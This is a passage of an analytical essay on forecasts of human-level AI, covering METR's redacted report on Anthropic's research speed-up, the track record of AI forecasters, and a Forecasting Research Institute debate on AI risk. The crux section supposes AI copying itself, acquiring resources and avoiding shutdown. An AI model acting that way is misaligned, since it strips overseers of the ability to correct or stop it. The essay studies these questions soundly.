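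This is far from 1.9, but the two ratios measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace. The OpenAI comparison is between two versions of the index over overlapping periods, and OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version. A company that starts behind can also accelerate more than the field. Suppose its models had been gaining 10 points a year while the industry's best models gained 14. If it then reached 19 points a year, it would be moving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the industry had been. METR's concern about Anthropic's slow early years is consistent with this kind of effect.

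OpenAI's researchers were using AI heavily. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5, and in October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI daily. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. If that much help adds so little to the pace of research, something other than labour may be limiting it, perhaps computing power or good ideas. Or the effect may be delayed, because a model released in October reflects research done months earlier.

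### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam objects to the benchmarks themselves. He estimates that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons predicted from the capabilities index are 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert in a particular job works faster than the generally skilled people who set its benchmark times.

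In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can sometimes finish a three-day task and still fail a fifth of 15-minute tasks, so very different impressions of the same company's AI may both be accurate. Whether the successes or the failures matter more for the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how reliable AI must be before a company can leave it to work alone.

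Naam's 33-fold gap would by itself delay human-level AI by only about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. His claim about growth is more serious. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend, so the gap is widening. If this continues, human-level AI will not arrive by the early dates, however good the benchmark scores look.

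However, OpenAI's data covers only the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and the company warns that their choices may change as models improve. If staff hand over harder work each month, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks until it changes the collection, but those tasks are less like ordinary work than OpenAI's are. Testing every new model on a fixed sample of real research tasks would avoid both problems.

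Naam and METR might also both be right, he about the 16 minutes and METR about the doubling. Naam's figures measure how long AI can work unsupervised, while METR's concern the pace of a company where people check AI's work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. A researcher who runs several agents at once and throws away the failures can work much faster even if none of the agents is reliable for an hour. Naam and METR would still disagree about what comes next, because replacing researchers requires AI that can work alone.

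Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can spend more on other things, such as staff and experiments. The economists leave open how much of the gain came from AI. If most of it came from higher spending, the speed-up of 1.7 and every forecast that starts from it are too high.

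### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic about intelligence explosions who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, is much more alarmed than he is but also called for far more concrete evidence. Naam thinks the redactions are irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

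Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but a company with weak evidence could give the same one, so it doesn't help outsiders guess what was redacted.

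Outsiders therefore have to treat most of the case as testimony. They know what METR concluded from the data but not what the data show, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often METR would reach such a conclusion if it were false. Suppose that before the report, Ruth and Felix both saw a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and that both think METR had an 80% chance of reporting one if it was real. Ruth thinks METR had only a 2% chance of reporting one if it wasn't. Felix puts that chance at 20%, because he thinks people who spend months inside a company are likely to adopt its view of itself.

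Ruth's odds after the report are 0.04 × 0.8 to 0.96 × 0.02, so she gives the speed-up a probability of 62.5%. Felix's are 0.04 × 0.8 to 0.96 × 0.2, so he gives it 14%. They started with the same view of AI and read the same pages, but they now differ by almost 50 percentage points because one trusts METR more than the other. Reading the full report might bring their estimates back into agreement. So might findings from a second group with the same access and no connection to METR.

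Facts support both of them. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR does accept access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. Anthropic offered one of the report's authors a job during the project, and the author declined. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. It also said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR had acknowledged, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

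In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators who hold none of its equity and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial standard, but it is debatable whether it meets the operational one, since it could not have written this report without Anthropic's cooperation.

METR has nonetheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined an August report in which Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less firm in the private version, giving a central estimate of just under 2 and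 acknowledging that the true figure might be higher. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published those findings. But an evaluator can be independent of a company's interests and still share its outlook. Both findings criticized Anthropic for taking fast progress too lightly, so they do little to reassure someone like Felix, who suspects METR of being too ready to believe in acceleration. Mowshowitz's remark that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration is better evidence on that point because, if true, it means the team reached its conclusion against its own expectations.

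Full disclosure might not have produced agreement either. The METR team saw the redacted evidence and still disagreed about it, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Their range of 1.3 to 3 covers both a mild speed-up and a large one.

### What this means for the second premise

This case counts against the claim that early evidence cannot distinguish between forecasts of dates in the next few years. In the model Kokotajlo's group used, a speed-up of 1.7 by November was very unlikely. When METR reported a speed-up of about that size, the group changed its dates and published the steps. If METR had found a speed-up of 1.1, the same method would have kept different runs of the model and given later dates, so the evidence could have counted for or against the group's view.

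The case shows much less about late dates. Suppose someone expects human-level AI in 2050 because she doubts that success at checkable tasks carries over to other work. METR's result should hardly change her forecast. A rapid rise in Naam's 16-minute figure might reasonably change it, as might reports from staff at AI companies that the main ideas now come from AI, because both would be evidence about the assumption on which she and Kokotajlo disagree.

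The disagreement about 2027 will also become easier to judge soon. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. Its arrival by then would favour the first forecast by 6.5 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by 0.9 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.6 to 1. Its absence would be weaker evidence if companies had deliberately slowed down, because Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that companies would not.

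## Whether forecasters revise their dates, and how accurate they have been

The AI Futures Project changed its dates within days of METR's report. Contrary to the critics' third premise, most forecasters who publish numbers don't explain away their failed forecasts. Many have moved their dates by a year or more, some first later and then earlier. Forecasters' accuracy is less impressive. The best-known forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much of AI, and those of 2022 to 2025 mostly expected too little.

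### Twenty years, in 1960

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job a man could do. Writers usually cite the prediction from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many old forecasts in context, dates it to 1960. It failed whichever date is right. Muehlhauser thinks people make too much of it, because Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But that caveat is more about employment than about what machines would be able to do. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

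The mathematician I. J. Good is a better test of the premise, because he gave dates repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. He therefore revised the 1978 date before it had passed, but his estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970. Someone reading him in 1970 could fairly have concluded that he didn't know the date, but not that he was covering up a failure.

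Much of the field became more cautious too. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The famous optimists had never represented the whole field. In the earliest known survey, of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The largest group therefore expected them after 2022, so their forecasts cannot yet be judged too early.

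### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested this by reducing 95 published predictions to one date each. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same spread. They concluded that experts had added nothing, since expert predictions resembled both non-expert predictions and those that had already failed.

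They also tested the suspicion that people expect AI to arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, so the data did not support it.

The finding about experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

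Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions by people working specifically on general AI, 47% of those by futurists, and 27% of those by other AI researchers. He still saw a tendency to choose such dates in all three groups, though it was weakest among the other AI researchers. The new range also covers 15 years, while the original covered ten.

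AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that keeps 65 predictions. People writing before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. If forecasters had agreed on a fixed date and kept to it, the later ones would have predicted a shorter wait. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and individual guesses varied so much that a modest change would be hard to see. The sample is also narrow, since Muehlhauser attributes about 70% of the forecasts to the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction in public also seem to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

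Even if the joke were accurate, it would not show that anyone had made excuses for a failed forecast, because the data mostly compare different people at different times. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 2010 was not revising a forecast that someone else made in 1960. Finding out whether people revise their dates requires following the same people, or at least asking the same question repeatedly.

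### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has asked the same question since 2016, about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio lists the dates by which researchers gave this a 50% chance:

| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In eight years, the distance to these dates shrank by 27 years. It would have shrunk by only eight if researchers had kept to 2061. Sarma and colleagues see the ability to capture reactions to events, such as the release of a new model, as a strength of repeated surveys. The largest change, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them. But AI Impacts also expanded the survey in 2023 from researchers at two publication venues to those at six, so some of the change may come from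 the difference in who answered.

All three moves were towards earlier dates, which is weak evidence that researchers were too slow to learn. If they could have foreseen the moves, they should have given earlier dates to begin with, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

Individuals have changed direction more often. In spring 2026 one forecaster charted the dates of well-known people who had published at least two forecasts of roughly comparable milestones. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025 most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The chart relies on generous judgements about whose definitions matched, so it is better evidence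 of the direction of each change than of its size.

The AI Futures Project gives its reasons for each change. Before April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, both forecasters concluded that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

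Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may be a sensible response to a surprisingly good model, but believers in early dates complain when sceptics make this kind of adjustment in the other direction.

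In August the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. Lifland and colleagues also announced that they would now assume in their forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had not been clear about this before, and only some of them had been assuming it. The new condition makes the forecasts more precise, but harder to score if governments or companies slow AI down.

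### Moving together or moving closer

Forecasters can all respond to something by moving their dates two years earlier and still disagree as much as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates were a little over two years apart before April and two years apart afterwards. Their revisions were also not independent. In August, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for the effect of AI on programmers than his own reading of the data suggested, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

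LEAP, the panel whose experts give AGI a median date of 2050, provides better evidence because the same people answer the same question more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

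The gap between those two groups therefore halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts widened. The averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, but some of them may still have changed their minds considerably, since one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity.

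### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters can revise their dates honestly and still be wrong. The most careful test of accuracy began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October of that year. The organisers set the questions before anyone knew the answers, and by mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions.

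Four of these were about what AI would be able to do. Three asked for the best scores on benchmarks of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

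| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. The four outcomes are far from independent, since they all depended on how fast the same kind of model improved. If they were independent and each group were a single forecaster, the four likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. If the outcomes amounted to a single piece of evidence, the ratio would be no more than about 4 to 1.

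Even that may overstate how well the specialists understood AI. Climate specialists were too optimistic about climate technology, more so than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. The climate specialists were different people from the AI specialists, but perhaps specialists in any technology expect it to improve quickly, and in AI that expectation happened to be closer to the truth. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

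Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

LEAP should eventually provide a much longer record. Since June 2025 it has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and its monthly surveys are due to continue until 2028. The experts include staff of five leading AI companies. Their answers hardly vary by occupation, and economists are not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between individual experts accounts for about half of the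 variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

AI has improved on benchmarks faster than the panel's early forecasts suggested. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

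Todd, a member of the panel, scored its forecasts in October 2026, along with his own and several other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company heads were slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of his results with LEAP's and one from the scenario *AI 2027*.

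| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard programming problems solved, end of 2030 | Median LEAP expert | 33% | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
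| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher surveyed in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on repairing real software, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Even Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

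Todd has written in favour of early dates, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so a sceptic might have chosen others. However, he didn't write the LEAP questions, and he reports his own failures. Two of his five formal forecasts were far too low, and a third, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. He also reports a success that sceptics can share, which is that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

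### AI 2027, marked by its authors

*AI 2027* is a harder test because Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors made dated predictions in it that most people considered extreme. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario and expressed each result as a speed, with 100% meaning that events were moving as fast as the scenario predicted. In February they estimated the overall speed at about 65%. At that rate, the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

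The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction, they got 75%, and the median was 84%. They thought this was a worse measure and, to their credit, used the less flattering figure as their headline.

Their treatment of the time horizon is harder to judge. Progress was only 66% as fast as on the curve they published in 2025, but that curve contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model, which is what the curve should have shown. The 104% figure is a fair test of the model, but because readers in 2025 saw the erroneous curve, the 66% figure is a better guide to how far to trust the group's published forecasts.

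By July new data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. This removed one of the scenario's clearest failures, a prediction that the best score for repairing real software would rise from 72% to 85%. The score rose by only 2.5 points. There are good reasons to concentrate on recent predictions, but dropping a bad result raises the average, which may explain part of the improvement since February.

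In August they listed other misses too. The scenario said the Chinese government would gather its AI companies into a single project by mid-2026, and it had not. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey they had picked showed no change, but AI did seem more prominent to them, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, though excuses usually start this way, and they still counted the miss in their published grading.

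### Being right about the next test

Predicting AI's recent test scores correctly does not show that a forecaster knows when human-level AI will arrive. For example, three forecasters might have seemed equally credible in early 2025. The first expected test scores to rise fast and human-level AI to follow soon. The second also expected scores to rise fast but thought human-level AI was decades away, and the third expected slow progress on both. If the scores of 2026 were ten times as likely on either of the first two views as on the third, the credibility of the first two forecasters should rise from 33% to 48% each. Further high scores could bring each of them close to 50%, but could never make one more credible than the other, because both expected high scores.

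The surveyed researchers' error about mathematics leaves the same choice open. Their median date for AI that could do every task better than people was 2042, about 12 years before their date for solving a famous problem. That order isn't absurd, because such problems have defeated the best human mathematicians. But a researcher who held both views has now seen the event she expected later happen first. She may conclude that AI is generally ahead of schedule and 2042 is too late, or that mathematics is unusually easy for machines and 2042 still stands. Her mathematics forecast was badly wrong, but that error alone isn't enough to decide between these conclusions.

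The 2022 tournament offers some direct evidence about whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. Its organisers compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This is only a rough guide to AI timelines, because the estimates concerned risks rather than dates and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

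Armstrong and Sotala give a reason to doubt that skill at forecasting nearer events carries over to forecasting human-level AI. Experts become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about the arrival of human-level AI. Forecasters can get some by predicting events along the way, but that feedback is about those events. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he had placed many of them halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. Extrapolating the faster trend would have been more accurate. That is some reason to trust extrapolation over the next year or two, but much less reason to assume the trend will continue until human-level AI arrives.

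Questions closer to the final event would be more informative. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which would do almost nothing to restore their reputation on AI.

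### Excuses after a miss and after a success

Anyone who learns from a missed date has to move it back. Doing so becomes an excuse if the forecaster denies having missed. *AI 2027* could lead to a dispute over whether its forecasters missed. Todd points out that the scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median dates. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario appeared, although the group's own model gave December 2028. If there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2027, he can correctly say that he never gave one a 50% chance of arriving by then, but this defence works only because he recorded the later date beforehand.

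This kind of record is important because, according to *AI prediction case study 1*, people often misremember their failed predictions as correct. The paper recommends judging a forecast by what the forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later clarifications.

People who expect human-level AI to arrive late face the opposite temptation, to raise the standard after a machine has met it. Sometimes raising it is justified. Many early AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Programs later mastered chess without revealing those principles, which was a good reason to stop treating it as a test of general intelligence.

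GPT-5.2 solved five problems in the programming benchmark's hard set, a result the median expert had forecast for five years later. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and between them they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. That is a good reason not to treat the jump as a revolution, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, which was about the best single model's score.

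Some sceptics have made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about mathematics, though Marcus may still be right to rule out AGI this decade. But Marcus can't claim that sceptics expected this progress all along.

A prominent forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon can be checked within months. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this forecast precisely enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gives the company some credit for naming a date, but says it should also have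 predicted the steps in between. Without those predictions, Anthropic had no agreed points at which to check whether it was falling behind. If the date passes without such a system, the company could admit the miss and give a new date, or it could decide that its existing models already fit the forecast.

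## Whether debate brings opponents' forecasts together

Forecasters often change their predicted dates for human-level AI after surprising AI results, but debating opponents seems to have much less effect. In the most thorough study so far, the two sides debated for eight weeks and could state each other's case well by the end, but they remained almost as far apart as when they began. The study was about the danger of AI, not when human-level AI will arrive, though part of the disagreement turned out to be about dates.

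### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mainly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years.

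Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Participants also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

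The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. The debate contributed little to this modest narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating.

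Researchers in other fields report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those projects included new studies that showed when each side's intuition held, whereas the 22 people debating AI could not run experiments to test forecasts for 2100.

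### A disagreement partly about dates

People who agree about how dangerous human-level AI will be can still disagree about when it will arrive, so the study's main result doesn't directly show whether debate changes when people expect it. But the institute also asked several questions about timing.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
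| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI does severe harm before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI does severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| AI does severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to many definitions of human-level AI. The groups almost agreed that it would exist by 2100. They may still have disagreed about when, since someone who expects it around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2080 could both give it a 90% chance of existing by 2100.

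The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed by 405 years about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics gave several reasons why this might happen long after powerful AI is developed. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, where the last few difficulties have taken years. Robots might lag far behind, because physical skills that people find easy are often hard for machines. Companies or governments might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

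The concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The groups differed mainly about when such harm would happen, so their dispute was to a large extent about how fast a capable technology changes the world, rather than about whether to fear AI.

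### How to measure a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and careful forecasts on four.

For each candidate event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate each participant's implied estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate if it didn't must then be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%, because the average of the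 two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal her current 20%.

The *value of information* of a question is the average size of the change its answer would make to a person's estimate, with each answer weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If *q* is her estimate before the answer and *p* her estimate after it, the size of the change is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

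This gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities than subtraction would. For Alice, the question is worth about 2% as much as asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. Most participants had a favourite question worth at least 5% as much as asking the oracle.

Some popular topics of argument had no value as evidence for the median person in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would write published review articles and bestselling apps by itself. People who expected capable AI did not always fear it. One sceptic, called Flint in the report, gave a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot would assemble the model Ferrari that Metaculus uses in its test of general AI, but said that this would make no difference to the risk.

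A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much closer two particular people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best crux due to be settled by 2030 was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

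The median pair for this question were Blake, a sceptic who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR reached that conclusion, Blake would rise only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap between them. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. Using a blend of the pair's forecasts, the researchers gave the first outcome a 22% chance. They calculated that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of about 1.2 points, or 5%. (A plain weighted average of the published figures gives about 21.7, so the reduction may be closer to one point.) The best crux therefore brings forecasts together mostly when nothing alarming happens, because the concerned person is reassured while the sceptic's forecast barely changes.

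A single question can greatly reduce a large disagreement if two people expect very different things in the near future but agree on what those things would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's full report gives an example with two invented people, one who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but the first gives that transformation a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove almost all of their disagreement. The Institute remarks that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no such question, because if there were, they would already disagree less. That is a reasonable expectation, though the example shows it doesn't always hold. Blake and Yael expected somewhat different things in the near future, but they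 mostly disagreed about what those things would mean.

### Why the groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations. One is that the participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because in a final survey each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other would have done. But as a reader of the institute's summary noticed, the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics knew that their opponents thought AI was hard to control, but may not have grasped that they treated disaster as the default.

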